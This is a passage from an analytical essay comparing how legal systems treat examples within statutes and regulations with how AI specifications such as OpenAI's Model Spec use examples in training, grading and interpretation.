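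The main objection to standard examples is that they weaken legal certainty. Under article 103 of Germany's constitution, the state may punish an act only if the law made it punishable beforehand, and the Federal Constitutional Court applies this requirement to the penalty as well as to the offence. A thief whose case is not on the list cannot tell from the statute whether he risks five years or ten, because that depends on how a judge compares his theft with the listed ones.

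Defenders reply that section 242 already defines theft, so a standard example cannot make anyone guilty of it. They say the examples only guide sentencing, and do so better than the words "especially serious" would alone. The Constitutional Court accepted the technique in 1977, in a case about treason.

This answers the objection better for listed cases than for unlisted ones. A burglar can tell fairly clearly from the list that he should expect the higher range. The dishonest official has much less warning, and for him the maximum sentence doubles. German courts also do not always treat the examples as mere guidance on sentencing. In 1985 the Federal Court of Justice compared them to elements of an offence and allowed the higher range for someone who had tried and failed both to break in and to steal anything.

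German lawmakers have sometimes decided that "normally" is too weak. In 1998 they moved home burglary from section 243 to section 244, making it an aggravated offence. A judge who convicts someone of it can no longer cite unusual circumstances to treat it as ordinary theft.

### The argument for a clause in AI specifications

The legal clauses suggest an argument that an AI specification should also state what effect its examples have:

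1. No specification can include an example for every case, so its readers will have to decide what an example means for cases unlike it.
2. The principle and the example together often leave that question open.
3. Without a stated default, readers will answer it differently.
4. A stated default would make their answers more consistent.
5. One or two sentences can state the default for every example in the document, so the cost is small.

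If these premises are true, a specification should have such a clause. The first two are hard to dispute. The Indian cases support the third, since judges reading the same two illustrations to section 106 disagreed about whether the illustrations limited the section. The need for rubrics in OpenAI's tests also supports it, though less directly.

The third premise holds even for a reader who asks what the author meant, as the October 2026 Model Spec tells models to do. Such a reader can still narrow the address rule, because he may wonder why the author chose a neighbour and come up with a sensible but wrong theory. A clause gives him information about the author's intentions that he could not get from the example.

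The fourth premise is the weakest. A judge who applies section 14D has the provision, the example and the clause in front of her. A trained model may have none of them. If its developers trained it on thousands of conversations in which an assistant refused to reveal neighbours' addresses, it may have acquired a habit of refusing that particular request. The clause is an instruction for interpreting a text, and a model following a habit is not reading one. The model could correctly explain that examples do not limit their principles and then give out a former colleague's telephone number. Similarly, a learner driver told to check her mirrors at a particular junction may know that the advice was general and still check them only there.

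How serious this is depends on how developers use the specification. If the text and the clause are both in the model's context, the model can apply the clause much as a judge would. A pipeline that supplies only the relevant section, like the one in *Constitutional adapters*, would leave out a clause in the document's introduction. The developer would have to add the clause to every section or have the pipeline insert it each time. Either fix would also help a grader that receives only extracts.

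A clause may be most useful when developers generate training data, because it can take effect before training. A model that is given the clause and writes practice conversations from the address example should include former colleagues and telephone numbers as well as neighbours and homes. The model trained on those conversations would benefit without seeing the clause. Kutasov and colleagues found a lasting effect from instructions that they removed before training, but those instructions were not about how to interpret examples, so the effect of a clause is still a guess.

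A developer could test that guess with a fairly small experiment. It would generate two sets of training conversations from the same specification, one with the clause and one without, and train a copy of the same model on each. It would then ask both copies for a neighbour's address and a former colleague's telephone number. If the clause works, the copy trained with it should withhold the colleague's number more reliably. The developer should also ask both for the address of a dental practice, to check whether that copy has merely learned to refuse more often.

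### What the clause should contain

An AI specification could use a clause as short as this: "An example does not limit its principle to similar facts. Where the principle leaves the example's own case in doubt, the example settles it. If they conflict, the principle prevails." The last sentence follows the law in Queensland and Singapore, although a mistaken example can make that choice harder than it looks.

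The draft leaves out the Irish and Australian rule that an example may extend a provision. That rule is useful where a parliament may need years to amend a statute, because an example can cover a case that the rule text missed. OpenAI can revise a principle within months. If it wants the privacy rule to protect dental practices, it can delete the word "private" or add a sentence about businesses, and everyone will see how far the change goes. A model that extended the rule from an example would have to guess how far to extend it. If it guessed too broadly, it might refuse to give patients the address of their own dentist. It would repeat that mistake in every conversation where the question came up, whereas a judge who makes the same mistake decides one case, and the losing side can usually appeal.

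A single default may also be too blunt. Some examples show what a model must always do, while others show only what is usually best, and the draft clause treats them alike. A drafter could use the German technique to separate them, adding the word "normally" to an example about tone so that a model could depart from it when it had a reason. The drafter would leave the word out of an example about helping someone build a weapon, because a model should always follow that one.

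## Examples listed inside the rule itself

Drafters often put examples within a rule's sentence, either in a list that ends in "or other" or after "such as". Suppose the invented privacy rule read "Do not disclose a private person's address, telephone number, medical records or other personal information", and a user wants to know when a neighbour leaves for work. The shorter rule left it unclear whether the neighbour's routine was covered. The list makes it easier to argue that it isn't, because every item listed is the kind of thing found in a file.

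Unlike a worked example, which describes a situation and its outcome, a list inside a rule names classes of things. Indian judges held that an illustration could not narrow its section, but judges in many countries readily let a list narrow the general words beside it. They mostly reason that a legislature does not waste words. If "personal information" has its full meaning, it already covers the listed addresses, telephone numbers and medical records, so a judge looks for something the list adds. A worked example that adds nothing to the rule, however, can still show a beginner how to apply it.

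A list also has fewer incidental facts, such as the day of the week or the product for sale, so what its items have in common should be easier to find. The list is clearly part of the law because it is in the same sentence as the rule.

### Three canons

In law, canons are the conventional guides to reading a text. They do not bind judges. Three of them, all with Latin names, deal with lists.

Under the canon *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a general term at the end of a list covers only things like the ones before it. A US statute protects social security benefits from "execution, levy, attachment, garnishment, or other legal process". Washington State managed the benefits of children in foster care and used the money to repay itself for their care. In *Keffeler* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that this was not "other legal process". Each process listed before that phrase uses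 a court or something like one to take control of a person's property for a debt, and the state had not done this.

*Noscitur a sociis* means that a word is known by its companions. If a word in a list has several meanings, the reader chooses the one that fits the other words, wherever it appears in the list. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the US Supreme Court interpreted a definition of "prospectus" that covered any "prospectus, notice, circular, advertisement, letter, or communication" offering shares for sale. The buyers of a company argued that their private contract was a communication. The court held that the other words referred to documents meant for wide distribution, so "communication" meant a public one.

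Under the principle *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, naming some things implies that the rest are excluded. A federal rule of procedure requires anyone who alleges fraud or mistake to give details. Lower courts had demanded similar detail from people who sued local authorities in Texas over police raids on their homes. In *Leatherman v. Tarrant County* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected that requirement because the rule named only fraud and mistake.

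A list implies that unlisted things are excluded only if it looks complete. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), a statute provided that an employer's standards "may include" a requirement that workers not endanger others. An oil refinery had turned away a man with liver disease for his own safety, and he argued that the statute allowed employers to consider only danger to other people. The court disagreed, partly because "may include" introduces an example. "Such as," "e.g." and a catch-all at the end of a list also show that the listed items are examples. The dispute is then usually about how similar an unlisted thing has to be to the listed ones.

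### Four crimes and a drunk driver

In September 2004 police in New Mexico arrested Larry Begay, who had threatened his sister and aunt with a rifle. He was a convicted felon, so he was not allowed to have a gun. Illegal possession usually carried a maximum of ten years in prison, but the Armed Career Criminal Act set a minimum of fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. Begay had twelve convictions for drunk driving, which New Mexico treats as a felony from the fourth conviction onwards.

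Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion, any crime involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court assumed that drunk driving was dangerous enough to meet that description but still held that it was not a violent felony. Justice Breyer reasoned that Congress would not have needed to list four kinds of crime if it had meant to cover every risky one. He concluded that other crimes had to resemble the four in kind as well as in risk. The four typically involved "purposeful, violent, and aggressive conduct", he wrote, and a person with a history of such crimes was more likely to deliberately point a gun at someone and fire it.

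Justice Scalia agreed that Begay should not get the longer sentence but rejected this reasoning. In his view, the only similarity that counted was the one the statute named right after "otherwise", a serious risk of injury. He would have set the minimum risk at that of the least dangerous listed crime, which he took to be burglary. He could not tell whether drunk driving was riskier than burglary, so he gave Begay the benefit of the doubt. He also noted that people can commit explosives offences through recklessness or negligence, so Breyer's common feature did not fit even all the listed crimes. Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that drunk drivers kill far more people each year than murderers do in the course of the listed crimes.

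The court struck down the clause in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson faced the longer sentence partly because of a conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Scalia, now writing for the majority, went through the court's four earlier attempts to apply the clause. In a case about attempted burglary, the court had compared the crime with the closest one on the list, a method that doesn't work for drunk driving because no listed crime is close to it. *Begay* required the crime to be similar in kind to the listed ones. In a case about a man who failed to report to prison, the court relied on statistics, and in one about fleeing from the police in a car, it relied on common sense backed by statistics. The majority held that the clause was too vague to be used to lengthen anyone's sentence.

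The four examples failed partly because each covered a wide range of conduct. As Scalia observed, a burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist may threaten violence in person or send a letter threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. A judge learns little about how much risk is "serious" from the word "burglary", but could learn more from a worked example that specified whether anybody was at home.

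The four crimes also had too much in common. All of them create some risk of injury, people usually commit them on purpose, and most involve an attack on somebody's property. Drunk driving has only the first of these features, so its status depended on which features Congress had in mind. A fifth example would have helped only if it lacked one of the three. If Congress had listed negligent homicide, for instance, Breyer could not have required a purposeful crime. An example of a risky crime that did not count would also have helped, but the list had none.

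Scalia compared the clause to a list of fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue and colours that "otherwise involve shades of red". The general phrase is clear enough on its own, but including navy blue among the examples makes it unclear which other colours qualify.

The majority in *Johnson* gave more weight to another problem than to the list. Judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined ordinary case of each crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a similar clause that had no list. It said the four crimes listed in the earlier clause were too varied to cure its vagueness, but it did not accept that a clause without them was therefore clear.

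### A riot and a law about shredding

Joseph Fischer was in the crowd that entered the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and forced Congress to suspend its certification of the presidential election. Prosecutors charged him with several crimes, including obstructing an official proceeding, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The first part of the obstruction statute punishes anyone who corruptly alters, destroys, mutilates or conceals a record, document or other object to keep it from being used in an official proceeding. The second part punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding".

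In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), six of the nine justices held that the second part covers only interference with records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding, although read alone it plainly covers a riot that stops Congress from meeting. Chief Justice Roberts relied on *ejusdem generis* and *noscitur a sociis*, and illustrated them with a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet or feed the animals, yell or throw objects at them, "or otherwise disturb them". Someone who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but has not broken the rule, because the listed acts all involve direct interaction with the animals.

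Roberts also argued that nobody would write a detailed list about evidence and then make it pointless in the next line. Congress had passed the law after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had shredded documents. The statute in force at the time punished people who persuaded others to destroy documents, but not those who did it themselves. If the second part covered all obstruction, it would also cover conduct already addressed by many narrower offences, some with much lower maximum sentences.

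Justice Jackson, who agreed with the majority, treated the examples as evidence of a rule's purpose. She discussed another of Roberts's hypothetical rules, a football league's ban on grabbing a facemask or helmet to injure a player, "or otherwise" harming one. Roberts had used it to show that insults were not covered, and Jackson added that the rule doesn't cover shooting or poisoning a player either, since anyone would expect the police to deal with that. On her reading, a list can exclude conduct much worse than its examples as well as conduct much milder.

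Justice Barrett replied for the three dissenters that the zoo sign has one list with a catch-all at the end, while the statute has two separate prohibitions with different verbs and objects. Her own football rule suspends any player who punches, chokes or kicks an opponent to remove him from the game, or who "otherwise interrupts, hinders, or interferes with the game". Players who storm the field just before a kick clearly break the rule, even if they never touch an opponent. The majority had objected that her reading makes the statute's list unnecessary, but she answered that the majority's reading does too, because a second part that bans all interference with evidence would already cover shredding.

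That reply seems right, and it removes much of the support that the majority drew from the examples. The majority's argument from the narrower offences is stronger, but it does not depend on the list. Barrett was less persuasive when she complained that the majority mentioned physical records in one place and testimony in another and so could not settle on a common feature, since records, documents and testimony are all evidence. The justices in *Begay* had trouble finding what the examples shared, whereas in *Fischer* the shared feature was fairly plain and they disagreed about whether it limited the words that followed.

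Ziemnick (2025) proposes in *The Association Game* that judges who use these canons should clearly identify the association they see among the words. Some scholars suspect that judges use *noscitur a sociis* to bring in their own policy preferences. If judges named the association, critics could at least test it against each item on the list, as Scalia did with explosives.

### Reading by word order

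Ancient rabbis had a more mechanical way to decide whether examples limit a rule. Jewish tradition attributes thirteen rules for interpreting the Torah to Rabbi Ishmael, who taught in the second century. Jewish Virtual Library describes them as an expansion of seven rules attributed to Hillel, who lived in the first century BCE, and suggests that the principles are older still. Several of the thirteen concern a general term, *kelal*, and a particular one, *perat*.

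According to the translation in COJS's *Sifra*, when a generalisation comes before a specification, "the specification applies instead of the generalization". For example, Leviticus tells people to bring offerings from their livestock, from the herd and the flock, so only herd and flock animals qualify. When the specification comes first, the generalisation applies, so the rule in Exodus on giving a neighbour "an ass, or an ox, or a sheep, or any beast" to look after covers any animal.

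Unlike the rabbis, an American judge who followed *ejusdem generis* would probably ask whether a pet monkey was enough like a farm animal to fall under the verse from Exodus. The principle that every word must count cannot settle which reading is right, because the judge's reading gives some effect to the ass, the ox and the sheep, and the rabbinic reading gives an effect to "any beast".

Another of Rabbi Ishmael's rules, which Jewish Encyclopedia's *Rules of R. Ishmael, the Thirteen* names *kelal u-ferat u-kelal*, applies to a list with general words both before and after it. The general words then cover whatever resembles the listed items. Deuteronomy lets pilgrims spend their tithe money on whatever they desire, on oxen, sheep, wine or strong drink, and on whatever they ask for. The Talmud preserves two accounts of what the four items have in common. In the first, they are products that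 come from other products and grow from the ground, and in the second, they descend from things that the earth brought forth. Water and salt fail both tests. A later rabbi explains that fish pass the first but fail the second, since they were created from the water. The rabbis knew from the order of the words to look for a common feature, as Breyer did in *Begay*, but they could not learn from it which feature to choose.

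Not everyone accepted the method. A verse about oaths in Leviticus mentions swearing in general, then swearing "to do harm or to do good", then whatever a person utters in an oath. Ishmael held that the verse covered only oaths about the future, like its two examples. His contemporary Rabbi Akiva read such passages as a broad inclusion with a small exclusion, and applied the verse to oaths about the past too.

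A convention about word order works if the author followed it deliberately. The rabbis believed that the author of the Torah placed every word with care. It is harder to believe this of a legislative committee, or of a company where several departments edit the same document.

### A list that does not decide alone

The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts states a general test, so readers don't have to look for a feature that its examples share. A term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. An annex gives an "indicative and non-exhaustive" list of 17 kinds of terms that may be unfair. One is a clause that automatically renews a fixed-term contract unless the consumer objects by an unreasonably early deadline.

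Suppose a gym renews every annual membership unless the member cancels six months before it ends. The clause closely resembles an example in the annex, but a court must still apply the general test and may consider the rest of the contract and the circumstances in which the member signed it. In *Commission v Sweden* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice held that a term on the list is not necessarily unfair and that a term missing from it may be. The court also accepted Sweden's decision to print the list only in the explanatory material for its legislation. In *Invitel* (2012), it held that the annex is not enough by itself to make a term unfair but is an essential element on which a national court may base its assessment.

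The annex has less influence than a German standard example, which normally decides the matter. But member states may adopt stricter rules than the directive's, and Germany's Civil Code lists terms that are void regardless of the circumstances.

No court has to work out what the 17 terms have in common, because the directive states its test separately. Scalia wanted to read the clause in *Begay* in much the same way, with the general words as the test. "Good faith" is hardly more precise than "serious potential risk", but a court applying the directive looks at a real contract. A business that loses can no longer rely on the disputed term, whereas a defendant who lost under the American statute went to prison for at least fifteen years.

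### One line of the Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out several "red-line principles". The first rules out any use of OpenAI's models to help cause "critical and high severity harms". The words "such as" introduce a list of these harms: acts of violence, the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance. Three of these items have their own examples in brackets, marked "e.g."

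A reader could treat the list as complete, as extending to similar harms, or as a guide to the meaning of the general words, which decide each case. The table applies these three readings to four requests for help with things the list does not name.

| Request | Closed list | Harms like those listed | General words decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a nerve agent, for no stated purpose | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
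| Emptying a pension fund with 100,000 members | Not covered | Depends on the common feature | Covered if the loss is severe enough |
| Dumping toxic waste in a town's water supply to save money | Not covered | Depends on the common feature | Covered |
| Secretly tracking a former partner's phone | Not covered | Probably not covered | Doubtful |

The closed reading follows from *expressio unius*, and also from Rabbi Ishmael's rule, since the general words come first. It excludes the nerve agent because the sentence lists cyber, biological and nuclear weapons but not chemical ones. The term "weapons of mass destruction", which normally includes chemical weapons, appears in the brackets, but only as an example of the three kinds already listed. OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant to exclude chemical weapons, and "such as" strongly suggests that the list is open.

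Anyone who prefers the middle reading has to find the feature the examples share. A grave violation of someone's rights fits most of them, though a cyber weapon might only shut down a factory. Danger to life doesn't fit, because mass surveillance is on the list and need not injure anyone, and neither does the number of victims, because a person can abuse one child. The pension fraud probably fails the rights test but meets a test of serious and deliberate harm to people. The answer for the waste dumping depends on whether the person must intend the harm or can just be indifferent to it. A model answering these requests would be in much the same position as the lower courts after *Begay*.

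The third reading treats the list as the EU treats its annex, and OpenAI's other statements mostly support it. A model should set aside a user or developer instruction that conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher one, so it should not stop at the literal items of a list. OpenAI also says the preamble should help when it is unclear how the Model Spec applies, and the opening of the 2025 version includes the goal of preventing serious harm of any kind to users or others. On this reading, the listed items still show roughly how serious a harm has to be. Tracking one person's phone is much less serious than mass surveillance. It could cross the line if the user meant to find and attack her, but it would then also facilitate an act of violence, which is already on the list.

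A lawyer who agreed with the majority in *Fischer* might object that if the first red line covered every severe harm, much of the next one, which deals with manipulation, exclusion and the erosion of civic participation, would be unnecessary. Barrett's answer, that overlap is common and does little damage, works here too. Overlap does even less damage in a set of public commitments, where a company may want to repeat itself. Jackson's upper limit, however, would make no sense for this list. A football league can leave a poisoning to the police, but a red line should cover any harm worse than those OpenAI listed.

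Under the closed reading, the pension fraud would fall outside this promise, which OpenAI makes for all deployments of its models. Other parts of the Model Spec would still restrict a model from helping with the fraud, because it is illegal.

In OpenAI's rule, the bracketed examples after "acts of violence" are crimes against humanity, war crimes, genocide, torture, human trafficking and forced labour. Most readers would infer that OpenAI did not mean a punch in a pub. The example after "child abuse" is the creation of child sexual abuse material, but nobody would infer that the rule doesn't cover beating a child. The same "e.g." seems to narrow the first item but not the second. Violence ranges from a shove to a genocide, so the examples help show which part of that range counts as "critical and high severity", while any abuse of a child is already grave. The grammar of the two items is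 identical, so readers need to know something about violence and child abuse to see the difference.

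## When an example contradicts its rule

The bracketed examples in OpenAI's red line leave its boundary unclear, but they do not contradict it. A contradiction is worse, because the reader cannot follow both the rule and the example and has to decide which one the drafter got wrong.

Most legal systems that have faced a conflict between a rule and its example follow the text of the rule, as the Indian courts, Singapore and Queensland do. The drafter wrote the rule to govern every case and the example to show how it applies in one, so disregarding the example usually does less damage than disregarding the rule.

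The law can instead let the example prevail, which protects people who relied on it. It would be harsh to blame someone who exactly copied an official example for not spotting the authorities' mistake.

Courts can also try to reconcile the rule and the example before letting one override the other. Queensland requires this, and the Privy Council came close to it in 1916, when it allowed courts to reject an illustration only as a last resort. The same author usually wrote both and presumably meant both, so the conflict may disappear on rereading. But sometimes no honest reading fits both, and a judge determined to reconcile them can still do so by straining the words.

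### Mrs Walton's trusts

An American parent who wants to pass on the growth of an investment without paying much gift tax can use a grantor retained annuity trust. She puts the investment into a trust for a fixed number of years and takes back a fixed sum each year, and her child gets whatever is left at the end. The taxable gift is the value of the investment minus the value, when the trust begins, of the payments she will get back.

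Suppose she puts in $1,000,000, keeps the right to $550,000 at the end of each of two years, and has to value those payments at an interest rate of 10%. The first is worth $500,000 today and the second about $454,500, which leaves a taxable gift of about $45,500. If the investment actually grows by 20% a year, the child will receive $230,000.

If she dies during the two years, the trust pays the remaining sums to her estate. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) counts the payments to her estate, the calculation stays the same. If it counts only the payments she lives to receive, it must reduce each one by the chance that she will have died by then. If she has a 98% chance of surviving to the first payment and a 95% chance of surviving to the second, the taxable gift rises to about $78,200.

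In April 1993 Audrey Walton put Wal-Mart shares worth just over $100 million into each of two such trusts, one for each of her daughters. According to the opinion reprinted in GiftLaw's *Walton v. Commissioner*, each gift was worth $6,195 if the estate's payments counted and $3,821,522 if they did not. The IRS did not count them and demanded about $4.5 million in tax. Meanwhile, the share price had fallen, both trusts had run out of shares by June 1995, and the daughters had received nothing.

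The IRS relied on Example 5 in a Treasury regulation. In that example, A keeps the right to a yearly payment from a trust for ten years, and his estate receives the remaining payments if he dies before then. Only the payments up to his death count. A's payment is a percentage of the trust's current value, whereas Walton's was a percentage of its starting value. The Tax Court could have used that difference to avoid the example but thought the difference had no substance.

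The regulation's text allowed payments for the holder's life, for a specified term of years, or for the shorter of the two. Walton had chosen a term of years, but Example 5 treated her choice as the shorter of that term and her life. To reconcile the text with the example, the IRS argued that the term-of-years option was for payments to an entity rather than a person. The court replied that the statute concerned transfers within families, not arrangements of that kind. The IRS's reading would therefore in effect eliminate the option.

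The court still had to decide whether the example was a reasonable interpretation of the statute, which did not mention the permitted term. Congress had passed the statute in 1990 because people were reducing the taxable value of their gifts by subtracting rights that would probably never pay out, such as a right to get the property back if they died within a few years. But Walton's payments were due whether she lived or died. The court also noted that when a trust benefited a charity, the IRS counted the payments due to an estate in full, which reduced the taxpayer's deduction. In December 2000 the court unanimously held that Example 5 was invalid.

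The example had been wrong from the start, and practitioners had objected to it for several years. Earlier in 2000 the same court had cited it to support its decision in *Cook v. Commissioner*, because neither side had questioned it. The judges said in a footnote to *Walton* that they would have decided *Cook* the same way without it.

The IRS accepted the ruling almost three years later in a short public notice, *Qualified Interests* (2003). In the corrected regulation, published in the IRS's *Qualified Interests* (2005), the Treasury kept the facts of Example 5 but replaced its last sentence, so that A's right now counts for the full ten years. It also revised Example 6 to match and changed the rule text so that the holder of a payment includes the holder's estate. Some commentators wanted the same treatment for certain payments that pass to a surviving spouse, but the Treasury added an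 example in which those payments do not count. The new text applied to trusts created on or after 26 July 2004, but the IRS promised not to challenge anyone who had already applied the changes to Examples 5 and 6.

### The electric motor

A federal lawsuit in the United States starts with a complaint, which under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure must contain "a short and plain statement of the claim". The rules took effect in 1938 with model forms to show how short a complaint could be. *An Infamous Illustration of Patent Infringement Pleading* (Michaels, 2013) quotes the rules' principal draftsman, Charles Clark, on the reason for the forms: "when you can't define you can at least draw pictures".

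Rule 84 originally presented the forms as indications of the right style, "subject to the provisions of these rules", so the rules outranked them. After a few judges rejected complaints that followed the forms, the rulemakers responded in 1946 by making the forms sufficient. In a note printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, they assured lawyers that the forms were safe to rely on.

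Form 18 was a complaint for patent infringement. The plaintiff stated that he owned a patent on an electric motor, that the defendant made, sold and used motors that embodied the invention, and that he had marked his own motors and given written notice. The form didn't require him to identify the defendant's motors or say which of the patent's numbered claims they infringed.

That was enough while a complaint only had to give the defendant fair notice. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete with one another. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the companies' behaviour was just as consistent with independent decisions. A complaint now had to contain enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face", and in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) the court confirmed that this applied to all civil actions.

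The meaning of Rule 8 had changed even though its words had not changed in substance, and the forms still reflected the old meaning. The rulemakers had recently had a chance to update them. In 2006 they revised the wording of every form and noted that the model complaints were far briefer than the ones lawyers usually filed, but they left the substance alone because the project was only about style. The Supreme Court adopted the revised forms on 30 April 2007 and decided *Twombly* three weeks later.

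In *In re Bill of Lading* (2012), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had to choose between *Twombly* and Form 18. According to Justia's *R&L Carriers, Inc. v. Drivertech, LLC* (2012), the patent covered a method for sending shipping documents from a lorry to its terminal, so that staff could plan the next load while the driver was on the road. R+L accused six companies of helping others to infringe the patent. To win, it had to show that somebody had infringed it directly. The court measured each complaint's allegations of direct infringement against Form 18 and held that where *Twombly* and the forms conflict, "the Forms control". The judges knew about the criticism of Form 18 but did not think they had the power to rewrite it.

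The court limited Form 18 to direct infringement, the only kind the form describes. It applied *Twombly* to the accusation of helping others infringe, part of which failed. A complaint alleging both kinds of infringement therefore had to meet two standards. The court treated the electric motor in the form as incidental, since the form could govern a patent on freight paperwork, but it treated the type of infringement as essential.

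Michaels would have made nearly the opposite choice. He points out that the drafters had rejected special rules for patent cases and included Form 18 to show that ordinary standards applied there, so treating the form as an exception reverses its purpose. He proposes reading it as an illustration of the *Twombly* standard for simple technology. A complaint about an electric motor could then be brief, while one about complicated software would need more detail.

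This would restore a single standard, but it fits the form poorly. A plaintiff could not easily tell whether his invention was as simple as a motor. Even for a motor, Form 18 contains little more than the conclusion that the defendant infringed, which is what *Twombly* ruled out. Judge Dyk of the Federal Circuit had been more candid in an earlier case. He thought a complaint that merely copied the form was inadequate, but accepted that Rule 84 required him to allow it, and hoped the rulemakers would change or remove the form.

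The repeal of Rule 84 and all the forms took effect on 1 December 2015. The official note, reproduced by Casemine, says that the forms had served their purpose, that lawyers could find others elsewhere, and that the repeal "does not alter existing pleading standards". That last claim is hard to reconcile with *Bill of Lading*, under which Form 18 had been the standard for pleading direct patent infringement. By the time of *Bot M8 v. Sony* (2021), the Federal Circuit was applying the plausibility standard to direct infringement claims too.

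Not everyone thinks the forms were what needed correcting. Spencer (2015), in *The Forms Had a Function*, argues that they protected the original policy of keeping the courts open to simple complaints, and that they became intolerable because judges had moved away from it. On this view, the conflict was evidence that the Supreme Court had misread Rule 8, and the repeal removed that evidence. Spencer has a point, because the people who wrote Rule 8 also approved the forms and knew what they meant by "short and plain". But lower courts had to follow the Supreme Court, so keeping the forms would have preserved the confusion without restoring the old policy.

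Repealing a rule also does not repeal copies of it elsewhere. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 84. Appendix of Forms* (2011) repeats the federal Rule 84 word for word, and under it, the state's forms are still sufficient. The copy may do no harm, because *Twombly* does not bind a state court interpreting its own rules.

### Exactly £5,000

The UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 introduced many new terms, and its second schedule explains them with 24 examples, each divided into "Facts" and "Analysis". Under section 188, the rest of the Act prevails over any example that conflicts with it. The section also allows a minister to amend the schedule by order, which is much quicker than passing another Act.

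In Example 10, a customer takes goods on hire-purchase for a total of £7,500, including a deposit of £1,000 and charges of £1,500. Neither counts as credit, so he has received £5,000 in credit. The Act originally covered credit "not exceeding £5,000", and the example showed that an agreement for exactly that sum was within the limit.

In 1985 the government raised the limit to £15,000. The outcome of Example 10 was still correct, but the example no longer showed where the limit was. If the government had instead lowered the limit to £4,000, the example would have contradicted the Act. Parliament had provided for such conflicts in section 188, so the new limit would have prevailed. The original Rule 84 also ranked the forms below the rules, but the 1946 amendment removed that safeguard.

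Section 188 would also apply to an example that was wrong from the start. Example 21 describes a card with which a bank guarantees its customer's cheques up to £30. According to the example's analysis, the bank gives the customer credit even if he has £500 in his account, because he could withdraw it all and go on using the card. A bank could object that it made its promise to the shops and never gave the customer permission to overdraw. If a court agreed, it could follow the Act's definition of credit and disregard the example. A customer who had relied on the example would then lose, even though Parliament had enacted the example as well as the definition.

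### Corrections to the Model Spec

OpenAI's release notes describe changes to the Model Spec mostly by topic. Up to August 2026, they do not identify any example that the company withdrew because it was wrong. Readers can compare the published versions to see that an example is gone, but they can't tell from this whether OpenAI considered it mistaken or redundant. The IRS, by contrast, identified the example, explained the error and gave a date for the change.

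The notes do show rule changes that could make an example outdated. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its refusal style with "safe completion", in which a model gives whatever help it safely can and is open about the limits. The first Model Spec's answer to the user who wanted shoplifting tips was a brief refusal. Helping a thief is still wrong, but an example with that reply could now teach a way of declining that OpenAI has replaced. The same update placed the top level of authority above the system level, where previously the two had been equal. An example in which a system message overrode a top-level rule could have been right until that change made it wrong.

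In the shopkeeper example from the first Model Spec, the principle was at fault rather than the example. Under the Queensland and Singapore rule, the principle would prevail, and a model that read the ban on facilitating illegal activity literally would have to refuse the shopkeeper, which OpenAI plainly did not want. This is the main difficulty with copying that rule into an AI specification. The rule is still a sensible default, because a bad principle affects many more cases than a bad example and drafters are more likely to notice it, but it will sometimes favor the wrong text.

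The October 2025 version settles some conflicts indirectly. An example has the same authority level as its section, so an example in a guideline section should give way to a root-level principle elsewhere. OpenAI also tells a model to disregard an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. Neither provision helps much when the example and the principle are in the same section, because they have the same rank and the model still has to decide which one is mistaken.

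If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That makes sense for a request about weapons, but it would work poorly for a conflict within the root-level section on real-world ties, where inaction could mean not answering someone who is lonely.

### What a model keeps

After the Treasury rewrote the last sentence of Example 5, lawyers who read the regulation saw the new outcome. But revising an example in an AI specification does not by itself change a model that has already learned from it, because the model does not look the example up again.

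Suppose a developer attached the lost-dog example to the invented privacy rule, so that a model gives a neighbour's address to a user who has found the neighbour's dog. The developer trains the model on thousands of conversations generated from the example, then realises that anyone can claim to have found a dog, and deletes the example. Deleting it does not change the trained model. Each conversation slightly adjusted a huge number of numerical settings, which the other conversations also adjusted, so the developer cannot simply find and erase the example's effect.

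The developer can train the model further on conversations with the same request and a better answer, such as taking the dog to a vet who can read its microchip. That will probably correct the answer about the dog, but if the model had extended the original lesson to a lost wallet or a misdelivered parcel, those answers may stay wrong. The Treasury revised Example 6 along with Example 5 because it could see that they were connected, whereas the developer has to find such connections by testing the model.

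The developer can leave the old conversations out of its next model's training data if it recorded which ones came from the example. It also needs to correct rubrics based on the example. If it uses the old model to help write the new training data, the next model may learn the same habit.

Older models can remain in service too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change developers' access to it at that time. The model and the first Model Spec both dated from May 2024, and OpenAI had since revised the Spec several times. A developer could put the corrected text into an old model's context, which would probably help, but the model might still respond as it was trained to when a request closely resembled the deleted example.

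### A grader with two right answers

A grader that receives the whole specification may find both the privacy principle and the lost-dog example relevant to the same answer. If the model under test refuses to give the address, a grader that follows the principle awards 7 out of 7, and one that follows the example awards 1. The same grader may give either score on different attempts.

OpenAI's published tests take the median of five scores, which can hide the problem. Three 7s and two 1s have a median of 7, so the refusal passes just as it would with five 7s. If the grader follows the principle 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, the refusal will pass about 68% of the time. Someone who saw only the results could easily conclude that the model is erratic, even though its answer never changed.

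A rubric would make the scores consistent, but whoever writes it must choose between the principle and the example, perhaps without noticing that they conflict. If the rubric follows the mistaken example, the grader will be consistently wrong. If developers use the scores as rewards in training, the model will learn the mistake too.

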